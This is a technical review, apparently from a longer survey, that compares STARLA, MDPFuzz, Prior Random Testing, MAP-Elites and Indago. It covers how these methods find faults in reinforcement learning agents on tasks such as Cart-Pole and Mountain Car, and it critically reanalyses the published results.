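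The agent doesn't always take the same action in every state of a group, though they write that it does. It would if the states had identical Q-values, but states in the same buckets can have slightly different ones. A state with Q-values of 7.3 for left and 7.1 for right falls into the same group as one with 7.1 for left and 7.3 for right, but the agent pushes left in the first and right in the second. In Cart-Pole, a pole leaning slightly left and its mirror image leaning slightly right could be such a pair.

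### Three objectives

STARLA first runs the agent 1,500 times from random starting states. The resulting episodes form the first population of the genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters its members and keeps the most promising ones. Each member is a complete episode, stored as a list of states and actions. The algorithm scores each episode with three numbers and searches for episodes that make each number as low as possible.

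The first objective is the return. A low return often accompanies unsafe behaviour if the designers wrote the reward with safety in mind, but the standard Cart-Pole reward is an unreliable guide. An episode in which the pole falls at step 30 does very well on this objective because its return is low, even though the study counts a falling pole as normal behaviour.

The second number is the probability that the episode is free of faults, as predicted by a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. The forest receives a list of ones and zeros that records which abstract states occur in the episode, but not their order. Zolfagharian and colleagues tried including the order and found only a slight improvement.

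To train the classifier, they combined random runs of the finished agent with episodes from its training, when it was still exploring and failed in more varied ways. Early episodes are weak evidence of how the finished agent behaves, so they made the chance of choosing an episode proportional to its number in the training sequence.

The third number is the action margin, which the researchers call the certainty level. At each step, STARLA subtracts the runner-up action's probability from the chosen action's, then averages the differences over the episode. A greedy DQN doesn't output action probabilities, so a tester has to derive them from the Q-values, usually with the softmax function, which turns larger values into larger probabilities. For example, Q-values of 24.0 and 23.9 give probabilities of about 0.525 and 0.475, a margin of 0.05. A gap of 20 points gives a margin of almost 1.

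### Does a small margin indicate a fault?

A small margin can mean at least three different things in Cart-Pole, and a tester can't tell which from the margin alone. If the pole is upright and the cart is near the centre, either push is fine, so the two values should be nearly equal. If the pole has tilted too far to save, both pushes lead to failure, so the values should also be nearly equal. A small margin is a warning only in the states between these extremes, where one push saves the pole and the other doesn't. A well-trained agent should have a large margin there, so a small one suggests that it hasn't learned how much the choice matters.

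The margin also misses confident mistakes. If the network strongly overestimates the value of the wrong push, the margin is large at the step where the agent goes wrong. Averaging also hides isolated close decisions, because one has little effect on the average over 124 steps.

Zolfagharian and colleagues make the more modest argument that a small change to an episode can easily lead an agent with a small margin to choose a different action, so altering such episodes is a way to explore new behaviour with little effort. This is plausible, but STARLA doesn't make full use of it, because it picks the step to alter at random instead of choosing the one with the smallest margin. The study's research questions concern the number of faults, the classifier and the rules that describe faulty episodes, so they don't address how much the margin contributed to the search.

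### Building new episodes

The main operation is crossover, which joins parts of two episodes. STARLA picks an episode through a small tournament that favours good scores, chooses a random step in it, and looks for another episode that passes through the same abstract state. Suppose episode A is in the abstract state (8, 7) at step 60, and episode B is in it at step 90 and leaves the track at step 130. Crossover then produces two new episodes. One joins A's first 59 steps to B's last 41, so it has 100 steps and ends off the track. The other joins B's first 89 steps to the rest of A, starting at step 60.

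STARLA doesn't run these joined episodes during the search, because the method is meant to avoid simulation. Instead, it adds up each episode's rewards and uses the classifier to estimate the probability of a fault. If the two states at the join differ physically, the episode contains a physically impossible jump. Zolfagharian and colleagues acknowledge that such an episode may be impossible under the physics or the agent's policy.

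The other operation, mutation, slightly changes one state in an episode, for example by moving the cart or tilting the pole. The agent then acts from the changed state until the episode ends. The change represents an imprecise sensor or an outside influence that the agent can't observe. Mutation is rare because this step does use the simulator. A search ran about 128 mutated episodes in Cart-Pole and 139 in Mountain Car.

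STARLA decides which episodes survive using the Many-Objective Sorting Algorithm (MOSA), which other researchers developed for software testing. MOSA gives the top rank to the best episode on each objective, whereas many multi-objective algorithms look for good compromises between objectives. The episode with the highest fault probability therefore survives even if its return is also high. MOSA ranks the remaining episodes by whether another episode is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one.

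An archive stores each episode that passes the threshold for at least one objective. The thresholds are a return of 70 in Cart-Pole or −180 in Mountain Car, a fault probability of 95 percent, and a margin of 0.04. The search stops when it has met all three thresholds, or after ten generations.

Finally, STARLA replays the suspected faults with the real agent. Whenever the agent departs from the stored actions, STARLA gives it the stored state instead of the true one. If the agent still chooses a different action, STARLA discards the episode. It counts a remaining episode as a fault only if the episode reaches an unsafe state.

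### How accurately the classifier recognises faults

The classifier's accuracy depends heavily on the bucket width d. Zolfagharian and colleagues trained it on 70 percent of the collected episodes and tested it on the rest. The table shows some of the widths they tried.

| d | Abstract states, Cart-Pole | Accuracy, Cart-Pole | Abstract states, Mountain Car | Accuracy, Mountain Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
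| 0.005 | 195,073 | 63% | 256,826 | 79% |
| 0.1 | 15,206 | 92% | 160,142 | 88% |
| 1 | 1,035 | 97% | 59,169 | 99% |
| 10 | 48 | 79% | 10,108 | 99% |
| 100 | 4 | 77% | 890 | 99% |
| 500 | not tested | not tested | 93 | 99% |
| 10,000 | not tested | not tested | 9 | 93% |

Very narrow buckets put nearly every state in its own group, so the classifier has nothing to generalise from, while very wide ones group safe and dangerous states together. The researchers chose d = 1 for Cart-Pole and d = 500 for Mountain Car.

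A program that always answered "no fault" would be right 65 percent of the time in Cart-Pole, where 1,378 of the 2,111 episodes were free of faults, and 80 percent of the time in Mountain Car, where 1,804 of 2,260 were. The narrowest buckets were therefore useless, but accuracies of 97 and 99 percent are large improvements over this baseline.

The reported recall equals the accuracy at every width, which happens when recall is averaged over faulty and sound episodes, weighted by the number of each. It therefore doesn't give the share of faulty episodes that the classifier recognised. But even if all the errors at d = 1 in Cart-Pole were missed faults, the classifier would have recognised about 91 percent of the faulty episodes.

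A bigger limitation is that the classifier judges complete episodes, which by the study's definition include the end state. A tester can tell from the cart's last position whether it left the track. The 97 percent result shows that the abstract states preserve most of this information, but not that the classifier can predict a fault from the early part of an episode.

This also affects the search. In the crossover example, the new episode gets its ending from B, in which the agent left the track. The classifier will probably rate the new episode as faulty because it contains the abstract states in which B failed. But the classifier was trained only on real episodes, so its rating doesn't show whether the agent would ever get from A's opening to B's ending.

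The final runs suggest that the agent often wouldn't fail in the episodes the search proposed. An average search proposed 5,313 faulty episodes in Cart-Pole and 2,809 in Mountain Car, but only 2,367 and 466 faults were confirmed, so at most 45 percent and 17 percent of the proposals were correct. Some proposals may have entered the archive because of a low return or a small margin. But a search that picks the episodes with the highest predicted fault probabilities also tends to pick those whose probability the classifier overestimates.

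### The comparison with random testing

Zolfagharian and colleagues ran STARLA 20 times on each agent. They compared it with 100 random samples containing the same number of executed episodes, and counted that number in two ways. The first count leaves out the 1,500 starting episodes, which would be reasonable if another company supplied them along with the agent, or if they came from a cheap simulator and the real tests used expensive hardware. The second count includes them, and the faults among them count towards STARLA's total.

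| Task and budget | Episodes run | Faulty episodes, STARLA | Faulty episodes, random testing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole, starting episodes free | 5,441 | 2,367 | 1,789 | +32.3% |
| Cart-Pole, starting episodes counted | 6,941 | 2,861 | 2,291 | +24.9% |
| Mountain Car, starting episodes free | 2,948 | 466 | 390 | +19.5% |
| Mountain Car, starting episodes counted | 4,448 | 657 | 591 | +11.2% |

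All four differences were statistically significant, with p-values far below 0.01. The second comparison for each task adds little evidence because it uses the same searches, with 1,500 random episodes added to both sides. The repeated runs show only that the result is stable for these two agents.

The researchers also tried starting populations of 500, 1,050 and 3,000 episodes, and STARLA found more faults than random testing each time. But in Cart-Pole, the classifier became less accurate when trained on fewer than 670 episodes.

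### Are these new faults?

The counts in the table measure different things for the two methods. Every fault in the random tests happened while the agent saw the true state of the environment, but most of STARLA's faults probably required false observations because of how the two tasks work.

With a deterministic agent and no randomness in either task after the start, each starting state leads to only one real episode. A joined episode starts in the same state as an episode STARLA has already run. If the agent sees only true states during the final check, it will repeat that earlier episode. The outcome can differ only if STARLA replaces at least one observation.

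This limits how many new faults could have occurred without replacements. In Cart-Pole, they can only have come from the 128 or so mutated episodes. Even if all of those were faulty, the other 2,239 of the 2,367 faults must either repeat an episode that STARLA had already run or depend on a false observation. In Mountain Car, the same applies to at least 327 of the 466 faults. These bounds would not hold if the researchers had added randomness to the tasks.

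Zolfagharian and colleagues defend the replacements on two grounds besides sensor noise and the lenient cosine measure. They assume a random environment, in which the same start can lead to different episodes, and they report that replacements were infrequent. More persuasively, they checked the abstract states that appeared in their descriptions of faulty episodes and found that position, velocity and angle varied little within each one.

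If the substituted states are close to the true ones, STARLA has found episodes in which small sensor errors at particular moments would lead to an unsafe state. That is useful to know about an agent that will run on imperfect hardware, but it concerns robustness to false readings, which the researchers had set aside to study functional safety. Random testing might also have found more faults if the testers had altered the agent's observations.

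A fairer comparison would count only distinct faults that occur with true observations, or allow both methods the same sensor errors. It could also count the kinds of failure each method found, because a thousand joined episodes may all share the ending of a single faulty episode.

### An easy target

Even if we accept the counts, faults in these agents were easy to find. The Cart-Pole agent averaged 124 of 200 steps, and about a third of its random episodes were faulty. A tester would expect to find a fault within about three random episodes, or about eight for the Mountain Car agent. STARLA raised the share of faulty episodes in Cart-Pole from 33 to 44 percent, which is useful for collecting many faults but hardly matters for judging whether the agent is safe.

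Kang and colleagues avoided agents like this because frequent failures can hide the differences between methods. Frequent failures could also have hidden some of STARLA's advantage, since no method could have found more than about three times as many faults as random testing in Cart-Pole.

Zolfagharian and colleagues reply that the many faults come from the standard rewards and that real applications would have far fewer. If so, their experiments don't represent the applications they have in mind. At a failure rate of 0.2 percent, the 1,500 starting episodes would contain about three faults for the classifier to learn from, although failures from the agent's training could add more.

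The researchers have a stronger argument that STARLA is worth using when episodes are slow to run, and their figures allow a rough estimate of how slow. In Cart-Pole, STARLA found 578 more faults than random testing, which would have needed about 1,760 more episodes to find as many. The search took 89 minutes, so it saves time only if an episode takes longer than about 3 seconds. In Mountain Car, STARLA found 76 more faults and the search took 65 minutes, so the threshold is about 7 seconds.

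A Cart-Pole episode took about 0.03 seconds on the computer Lin and colleagues used, roughly a hundredth of the threshold. In a simulator that needs 30 seconds per episode, the same advantage would save about 13 hours. The experiments covered only the two fast tasks, so it is unknown whether STARLA would keep its advantage in a slower simulator.

### Estimated values in place of optimal ones

STARLA's way of grouping states is called Q\*-irrelevance abstraction, where Q\* refers to the Q-values of the best possible policy. The approximate version usually requires grouped states to have nearly identical Q-values under that policy (*Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Merging such states loses little that matters for choosing good actions.

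STARLA uses the tested agent's own estimates, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Zolfagharian and colleagues make this substitution deliberately. They argue that an agent that has learned the same values for two states perceives them as the same, so a test of the agent should treat them as the same too.

However, an agent may fail because it gives the same values to two states that differ. Suppose the network rates both pushes at about 24 whether the cart is safely near the centre or moving fast towards the edge and needs correcting at once. STARLA puts the two states in one group, so the classifier can't use that group to tell a safe episode from a dangerous one. It has to rely on other states in the episode, such as later ones in which the network gives lower values because the cart is almost off the track. STARLA should therefore be better at detecting trouble that already shows in the agent's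 Q-values than at finding the earlier misjudgement that caused it.

The Mountain Car results suggest that the estimates can be very wrong. The agent loses one point per step for at most 200 steps. Its average return was −125 over an average of 112 steps, so the penalty for crossing the left border can't have been in the thousands. Accurate Q-values would all lie within a few hundred points of zero, and with a bucket width of d = 10,000 they would all fall into the same bucket. Yet the researchers found nine abstract states at that width. Two buckets for each of the three actions would allow only eight combinations, so the estimates for at least one action must have spanned at least three buckets, a range of more than 10,000 points. Unless the code rescaled the values, some of them were wrong by thousands.

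The classifier was still 99 percent accurate with the 93 abstract states at d = 500, another width at which accurate Q-values would fall into one bucket. The Q-values seem to have indicated roughly which state the car was in, because similar positions and speeds produced similar Q-values even if these were poor estimates of future reward. If so, a plain grid over the car's position and speed might have worked as well. Zolfagharian and colleagues avoided raw states because these can be very complex in real applications. That is a good reason when the agent sees camera images, but on tasks with two or four state variables, comparison with a grid would have shown whether the Q-values added anything.

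The groups can also be incomplete. When the researchers ran the agents further, they found on average 209 abstract states in Cart-Pole that were missing from the original 1,035, and 8 in Mountain Car that were missing from the original 93. The classifier ignores such states, so it has the least information when an episode reaches unfamiliar states.

### How much access STARLA needs

Zolfagharian and colleagues call STARLA a "data-box" method, their term for one that needs an agent's training data but not its internals. Kang and colleagues use the same label. Lin and colleagues call it "white-box" instead, and say that it also depends on test cases already labelled as passing or failing.

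Neither label fits exactly. STARLA doesn't need the network's weights or code, but it needs a Q-value for every action in every state it processes, and training data consisting of states, actions and rewards doesn't include those values. The thesis *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring* goes further and calls the companion monitor SMARLA "black-box", although SMARLA also reads Q-values. A DQN outputs these values directly, so a developer could supply them without revealing anything else.

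A tester who sees only the agent's actions could still run the starting episodes, search for low returns and mutate states. The tester would need another way to group states before using crossover or the classifier, and could not use the action margin.

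## Does guided testing beat random testing?

STARLA found 11 to 32 percent more faulty episodes than random testing, but it works only with agents that supply a Q-value for every action. Other methods guide the search with different signals. A tester can look for episodes with low returns, on the theory that they came close to failing, or for novel episodes, which are unlike any seen before. A tester can also try to increase coverage, which measures how much of the agent's behaviour or network the tests have exercised. Novelty and coverage are closely related, since a novel episode adds to coverage. A person who understands the task can also say which starting states look hard.

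None of these signals beats random testing in every case. Guided methods usually find more failures on agents that fail fairly often, but several well-known methods took longer than random testing to find a single failure on agents that fail only once or twice in 1,000 episodes.

### Neuron coverage

In ordinary software testing, coverage is the share of a program's code that the tests run. A bug in an untested line will go unnoticed, so testers try to reach every line. Neuron coverage, the equivalent for neural networks, is the share of neurons that become active during the tests. A neuron usually counts as active if its output exceeds some threshold.

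The comparison with code is loose because a network's decisions depend on how strongly many neurons respond at once. A DQN might push the wrong way at a tilt of 8 degrees even if earlier tests have activated all its neurons.

*Does Neuron Coverage Matter for Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Trujillo, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues, 2020) measured neuron coverage in two publicly available DQNs trained on Mountain Car. Model A, which had four hidden layers, averaged 95 percent coverage during training but reached the flag in only 42 percent of test episodes. Model B, which had two, averaged 86 percent coverage and reached the flag in 77 percent. Both success rates are inflated, because the researchers ran test episodes only after training episodes in which the car had reached the flag.

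Trujillo and colleagues also calculated the correlation between coverage and reward. It was −0.06 for Model A, essentially no linear relationship, but −0.56 for Model B, where higher coverage tended to go with lower reward. The claim that coverage is unrelated to reward therefore fits only Model A. The researchers suggest that exploring widely activates more neurons but also includes many actions that don't help the car. Random actions can explain only part of the negative correlation, since their rate had fallen to 1 percent within the first 100 of each 1,000 training episodes.

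A negative correlation could be useful to testers, who are looking for episodes that go wrong. If high-coverage episodes earned less because the agent was in unfamiliar states, searching for coverage would be a good way to find failures. The experiment doesn't settle this, because it didn't compare a set of tests chosen for coverage with a random set.

Evidence from other networks is discouraging for coverage-guided testing. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier work in which a coverage-driven method found fewer defects than a gradient-based one. *Bridging the Gap Between Models in RL*, a paper on testing learned policies, reports that recent studies found increasing neuron coverage to be unhelpful in some cases and possibly harmful.

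### How MDPFuzz searches

The fuzzer in *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2022) needs only the agent's return and the states it passes through. Pang, Yuan and Wang decided against neuron coverage because it requires access to the network and treats each input separately, whereas an agent responds to a whole sequence of states. The fuzzer changes only the starting state, since altering a state halfway through an episode could produce a situation that would never occur.

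The fuzzer begins with a pool of randomly drawn starting states. It runs the agent from each one, and again from a slightly shifted version, to measure how sensitive the return is to small changes:

sensitivity = |R − R′| / size of the shift

Here R is the return from the original start and R′ is the return from the shifted one. A start whose return falls from 180 to 150 after a shift of 0.01 has a sensitivity of 3,000, while one whose return falls from 180 to 179 after the same shift has a sensitivity of 100. The fuzzer picks starts from the pool in proportion to their sensitivity, so it would pick the first start 30 times as often as the second.

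The fuzzer then makes a small random change to the chosen start and runs the agent. If the agent fails, the fuzzer records the failure. If the agent passes, the fuzzer adds the new start to the pool only if its return is lower than the chosen start's or its episode is unfamiliar.

To judge unfamiliarity, MDPFuzz estimates how densely earlier episodes cover the states in the new one:

density = p(s₀) × p(s₀, s₁)/p(s₀) × p(s₁, s₂)/p(s₁) × …

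Each fraction estimates how likely the next state is, given the current one. The fuzzer needs only two statistical models to compute these fractions, one for single states and one for pairs of consecutive states. Both are Gaussian mixtures, which describe a distribution as a sum of bell-shaped clusters. An episode counts as unfamiliar if its density is below 0.01. In an example from Pang and colleagues, an episode has a density of 0.008, so the fuzzer adds its starting state to the pool and updates both models. The update raises the episode's density to 0.048, and similar episodes no longer count as unfamiliar.

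The calculation took 0.25 seconds per episode on a driving task, regardless of how many episodes had come before. Directly comparing a new episode with 1,000 earlier ones took 54 seconds.

Pang and colleagues ran MDPFuzz for 12 hours on each of five models, including two that drove cars in the CARLA simulator, and found at least 80 crashes in each. They reported far fewer crashes when they turned off the density rule. They didn't compare MDPFuzz with random testing, but we can make a rough comparison for one of the driving agents from their figures. Two hours of random sampling, probably several hundred starts, produced one crash. In the 12-hour search that followed, about 162 of 3,477 changed starts led to crashes, or nearly 5 percent. The search seems to have raised the crash rate at least tenfold, although the random-sampling rate is very uncertain because it is based on one crash.

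### Repeating the MDPFuzz experiments

Mazouni and Gotlieb found serious bugs in the published code. In Coop Navi, a task in which several agents must reach landmarks without colliding, the pool stored references to the starting states instead of copies. Each state changed as its episode ran, so the pool filled with final states, where the agents had already collided or finished. The code also calculated shifted starts for the sensitivity measure but never used them. In Bipedal Walker, about 20 percent of the supposedly changed starts were identical to the originals.

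The comparison with a simpler fuzzer that omits the density rule had problems too. The published code included this fuzzer only for Bipedal Walker, and even there it calculated every density without using the results. Mazouni and Gotlieb suspect that the original experiments did the same. If so, the simpler fuzzer lost its main advantage, which is that it can run more tests in the same 12 hours. With the bugs fixed and the unnecessary calculations removed, it found more failures than MDPFuzz on three of the four tasks, all except CARLA.

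They then rewrote both fuzzers from scratch and tested them on seven tasks, adding Cart-Pole, Lunar Lander and Taxi, in which the agent drives passengers around a grid. Every method had 5,000 tests, and the fuzzers used 1,000 of these to fill their pools. The simpler fuzzer found at least as many failures as MDPFuzz on every task, including 33 percent more on CARLA and 175 percent more on an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The density calculations also more than doubled the total running time on every task except CARLA, where the simulation is slow.

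Mazouni and Gotlieb tried three thresholds and 20 combinations of the other two settings, and none made the density rule clearly worthwhile. They also noticed that most densities were either close to zero or enormous. This happens because the formula multiplies the density by a new factor at each step, and a Cart-Pole episode in their experiments could last 400 steps. If every factor is 0.9, the final density is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹, and if every factor is 1.1, it is about 4 × 10¹⁶. A small error in the models, repeated at every step, can therefore determine whether an episode counts as unfamiliar.

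Both fuzzers still beat random testing on six of the seven tasks, so the replication is evidence against this measure of coverage rather than against fuzzing. On Lunar Lander, where the agent failed from about 0.5 percent of starts, all three methods found about the same number of failures. To find out why, the researchers tested 4 million evenly spaced starts. Many of the failures lay close together in one corner, a cluster the fuzzers should have been able to exploit but didn't. The researchers had expected the failures to be scattered evenly, which would have given a fuzzer no pattern to follow.

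### Starting with the hardest cases

Prior Random Testing, the method of Lin and colleagues, relies on a person to say which starting states are hardest. In Cart-Pole, the hardest starting states have the cart far from the centre and moving fast, with the pole already tilting. In Lunar Lander, they have the lander starting with a strong push. In Mountain Car, they have the car at rest near the bottom of the valley.

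An agent can pass a hard test and fail an easier one, so the method also spreads its tests over the whole range of starts. Suppose a start is a number between 0 and 1, and earlier tests used 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The method tries 1 next because it is 0.3 from the nearest earlier test, farther than any other start. It then tries 0.5, which is 0.2 from both 0.3 and 0.7.

Finding the emptiest point exactly takes too much computation when each start has several numbers, so the method sets one number at a time. It chooses the number with the widest gap, sets a value in that gap, and then considers only the earlier tests with similar values when it sets the next number.

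This procedure favours the edges of the range, which suits Cart-Pole and Lunar Lander because their hardest starts are there. For Mountain Car, Lin and colleagues used a formula that swaps the edges and the middle. A setting called confidence determines how close each new value stays to the ideal point. The method makes all these choices without using the agent's states, actions or rewards, so it doesn't learn from the tests it has already run.

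Lin and colleagues compared it with random testing and several guided methods on agents that failed in 56 to 226 of 100,000 random tests. They repeated each search 20 times. The table gives the average number of tests needed to find the first failure. CureFuzz is the fuzzer that He and colleagues also used, and MAP-Elites searches for low returns across many kinds of behaviour.

| Task | Failures per 100,000 | Prior Random Testing | Random testing | MDPFuzz | CureFuzz | MAP-Elites |
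|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 226 | 62.65 | 491.5 | 2,341.4 | 2,182.6 | 1,616.5 |
| Lunar Lander | 164 | 70.15 | 532.8 | 616.1 | 613.5 | 566.9 |
| Mountain Car | 56 | 444.3 | 2,177.1 | 96.0 | 1,502.4 | 656.1 |
| Humanoid | 112 | 524.9 | 1,261.3 | 1,268.0 | 1,116.6 | 1,789.3 |

Prior Random Testing needed the fewest tests on every task except Mountain Car. Its lead is least certain on Humanoid, where its advantage over CureFuzz and MAP-Elites wasn't statistically significant and random testing seems to have been unlucky. An agent that fails in 112 of 100,000 tests should first fail after about 893 random tests on average, not the 1,261 in the table. Compared with that expected figure, Prior Random Testing saved about 41 percent of the tests, rather than 58 percent. The corresponding saving on Cart-Pole is 86 percent.

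The comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from human knowledge. The method also spreads its tests more evenly than random testing, which could help by itself. A version that spread its tests evenly without favouring the hard starts would have separated the two effects. The people who chose the hard region also chose the range of starts, which made it easier to put hard starts at the edges.

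In Mountain Car, the human guess was slightly wrong. The failures lay to the right of the starts that Lin and colleagues had picked as hardest, but the method still needed only about a fifth as many tests as random testing.

### When reward is a useful guide

On Cart-Pole, the fuzzers did much worse than random testing because the reward gave them almost no guidance. Every passing run earns exactly 500 points, so a changed start that passes never has a lower return than the passing start it came from, and only the density rule can add it to MDPFuzz's pool. Sensitivity is also zero unless the shifted start fails.

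That explains why the reward didn't help, but not why MDPFuzz needed almost five times as many tests as random testing. It probably needed more because of how it generates tests. It began with 2,000 starts that the agent had passed and changed them a little at a time. Failures in these agents tended to cluster, so a small change to a passing start usually led to another passing start, whereas any random test can land inside a failure region.

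On Mountain Car, the reward is a nearly ideal guide. A return of −190 means the car was about ten steps from failing by reaching the 200-step limit. Lin and colleagues found that starts with low returns surrounded the failure region, so a fuzzer that keeps starts with lower returns will move towards that region.

The other two tasks fall between these extremes. On Lunar Lander, many passing starts in the middle of the range also had low returns, and MDPFuzz ran many of its tests there. On Humanoid, starts with high returns surrounded some of the failures, so to reach those failures the search would have had to go through starts that looked safe.

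Lin and colleagues trained these agents with PPO, TQC and DSAC-T, so none of them was a DQN. The explanation for Cart-Pole should still apply to DQNs, because a passing run earns 500 points whichever algorithm trained the agent. On the other tasks, the explanation also depends on where the particular agent does badly.

The problem on Cart-Pole is the choice of signal, and a tester could choose a better one. For example, a fuzzer could look for starting states from which the pole tilts furthest, even if it never reaches 12 degrees. A run that reached 11 degrees would then count as more promising than one that stayed below 2. The comparison didn't include such a fuzzer, so it doesn't show that guided search in general fails on Cart-Pole.

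### The tests that the totals leave out

The averages for MDPFuzz and CureFuzz omit a large part of the testing they required. Lin and colleagues gave both fuzzers 2,000 randomly generated passing starts before counting began. MDPFuzz's average of 96 tests on Mountain Car can't include these starts. Adding them would raise the figure to 2,096, close to the 2,177 that random testing needed.

Collecting those starts is a form of random testing. If 56 in 100,000 tests fail, a set of 2,000 random tests has about a 67 percent chance of including at least one failure. At the Cart-Pole agent's failure rate, the chance is 99 percent. So a tester who wanted only one failure would usually have found it before either fuzzer began to search.

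As with STARLA's starting episodes, leaving the preparation out of the count is reasonable if the runs already exist. For a tester starting with nothing, MDPFuzz's lead on Mountain Car comes mostly from that omission.

Computing time also matters. On Cart-Pole, MDPFuzz took about 0.2 seconds per test and random testing about 0.03, so random testing could run six tests in the time MDPFuzz ran one. On Mountain Car, Prior Random Testing needed more than four times as many tests as MDPFuzz to find its first failure, but took 2.2 seconds, compared with 4.7 for MDPFuzz.

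### The first failure or the total

Mazouni and Gotlieb's replication of MDPFuzz and the comparison by Lin and colleagues seem to conflict on whether fuzzers beat random testing. Much of the conflict arises because Mazouni and Gotlieb counted all failures in 5,000 tests, while Lin and colleagues stopped at the first failure.

*Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) found that MAP-Elites produced about three times as many failures on Lunar Lander as random testing. In the table above, however, MAP-Elites took slightly longer than random testing to find its first failure on the same task. Both results make sense because MAP-Elites begins with random tests and concentrates on a promising area once it has found one. Mazouni and colleagues made the first 1,000 of its 5,000 tests random. If Lin and colleagues kept that setting, about four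 in five of their searches would have found a failure before guided testing began.

The benefit of guided testing also depends on how strong the agent is. Random testing finds a failure in a weak agent almost at once, but a guided method can still find more failures in total by searching near those it has already found. If the agent fails once in 1,000 episodes, the first failure is hard to find, and a method that learns from failures has nothing to learn from until it finds one.

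This may explain why the fuzzers beat random testing on Cart-Pole in the replication but did much worse than random testing in the later comparison. Mazouni and Gotlieb trained their Cart-Pole agent with Q-learning and describe Lunar Lander, which had a failure rate of 0.5 percent, as by far the hardest of their tasks to test. Their Cart-Pole agent therefore probably failed more often than that, and much more often than the PPO agent, which failed 0.23 percent of the time. A weaker agent has more passing starts right next to failing ones. On Cart-Pole, only those passing starts have a sensitivity above zero, so the fuzzer would pick them repeatedly.

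Which count to use depends on why someone is testing. A company that will reject an agent after one serious failure should care about the first failure. A developer who wants to repair the agent needs more than one example, though many similar failures are of little use.

### Many failures or many kinds

Mazouni and colleagues argue that testers should look for varied failures rather than as many as possible, since testers learn little more from many versions of the same crash than from one. To find varied failures, they adapted MAP-Elites, an algorithm other researchers had used to find varied solutions to a problem.

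The method places each episode on a 50-by-50 grid according to two numbers. For Lunar Lander, these are the lander's horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touches the ground. Each cell keeps the start with the lowest return found so far, and the method creates new tests by changing the starts it has kept. A related method, Novelty Search, looks for unusual behaviour regardless of the return.

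On Lunar Lander, MAP-Elites found failures in almost three times as many cells as random testing did (189 percent more). On Bipedal Walker and Taxi, neither method found failures in significantly more cells than the other, although MAP-Elites found more failures in total, by 30 percent on Bipedal Walker and 12 percent on Taxi.

The researchers also measured variety by recording the final state of each failed episode and averaging its distance from the three most similar final states. By this measure, however, the failures that MAP-Elites found on Lunar Lander were up to 30 percent less varied than those from random testing. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the lander first touched down in many different places but then often hit the same edge of the landscape.

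A simpler reason may be that this measure penalises a method for finding more failures, because three times as many points in the same area will be closer together even if they are equally spread out. The Taxi results fit this explanation. MDPFuzz found 27 percent fewer failures than random testing there, and its failures were up to 50 percent further apart. Comparing equally large random samples of failures from each method would remove the effect.

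The Taxi result also conflicts with the replication, in which the same group found that MDPFuzz beat random testing on this task with the same number of tests. One possible reason is that the fault diversity study counted only distinct failing starts. Taxi has a limited number of starts, so a fuzzer that makes small changes may often return to one it has already tried.

Measures of variety also depend on which aspects of behaviour the tester records. On Bipedal Walker, Mazouni and colleagues tried four pairs of aspects, such as the robot's distance from the goal and the angle of its body. Depending on the pair, Novelty Search found anywhere from about 20 percent fewer failures than random testing to 90 percent more. MAP-Elites varied less, and found at least 11 percent more than random testing with every pair.

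Lin and colleagues also report that Prior Random Testing had the greatest diversity of all the methods they compared. But they measured the diversity of the tests, not of the failures, so a method designed to spread its tests evenly will naturally score well. Their maps of the tests are more informative, and show that on Cart-Pole, MAP-Elites found many failures but missed a group in which the cart started at the far left and almost at rest. Lin and colleagues judged that MAP-Elites would probably still miss this group with more tests, because it kept returning to failures it had already found.

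### Learning from failures during training

Developers can usually also guide testing with the record of where the agent failed during training. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) uses this record in a tool called Indago. The tool trains a small neural network to predict from the starting conditions alone whether the agent will fail. This network is called a surrogate because it substitutes for running the agent, which takes more compute. A search algorithm then looks for starting conditions with a high predicted chance of failure, and Indago runs the agent only from the ones with the highest chance it finds.

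Because failures early in training are weak evidence about the finished agent, Biagiola and Tonella discarded the first 10 to 50 percent of the training episodes, depending on the task. Indago can also improve a starting configuration by calculating which of its numbers most influences the prediction and changing that number. In a parking task, for example, it might turn the car to face away from its space.

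Indago was tested on agents that parked a car, walked as a humanoid robot and drove around a track. None of them was a DQN. Indago found 50 percent more failures than the method of Uesato and colleagues, which also predicts failures from training data but generates many random starting conditions and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of failure. The failures Indago found were also about 78 percent more diverse, measured by how they were spread across groups of similar starting conditions.

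The predictions were poor by ordinary standards. In the parking task, the network was right 24 percent of the time when it predicted a failure, and it recognised only 17 percent of the failures. For the humanoid, the figures were 62 and 48 percent. Biagiola and Tonella point out that a search needs only a rough direction from the predictions. Failures made up about 3 percent of the parking agent's later training episodes, so even predictions that are right 24 percent of the time could save a lot of tests.

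Here too, counting failures per test leaves out search time. Indago searched for 5 seconds before each parking or humanoid test and 30 seconds before each driving test. At the speed Lin and colleagues measured, random testing could run about 16 humanoid episodes in 5 seconds. Indago's advantage in failures per test is therefore most valuable when running the agent is slow or expensive.

Pang and colleagues object that methods based on training data have difficulty finding new kinds of failure. A network can't learn to recognise a weakness that never appeared in training. Some agents also fail too rarely in training for a network to learn much from their failures. In another experiment with easier training conditions, the parking agent had only 17 usable failures and the driving agent 13. Biagiola and Tonella then trained the network to predict how close each episode had come to failing, measured,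 for instance, by how far the car strayed from the centre of the track. Unlike the Cart-Pole reward, this gives the search information from passing episodes.

Later work has tried to make the search more varied and the comparison fairer. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) adds a second goal to Indago's search, which is to find starts that differ from each other as well as starts likely to lead to failure. Xu and colleagues identify two problems with how researchers evaluate such tools. The label on a training episode may be out of date, because the finished agent may have learned to handle a start from which it once failed. Indago's recommended setting also begins each search from a recorded failure, so the search can return to an old failure and count it as new. They therefore ran the finished agent again from the recorded starts and counted only failures that weren't already known.

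## Can evaluation detect faults planted on purpose?

CureFuzz found 77 failures in one Cart-Pole agent, but it may have missed any number of others. Except on small tasks where a tester can map an agent's failures, the total is unknown, so testers can't calculate what share of the faults a method finds. Mutation testing avoids this problem by planting known defects and checking which ones the tests detect.

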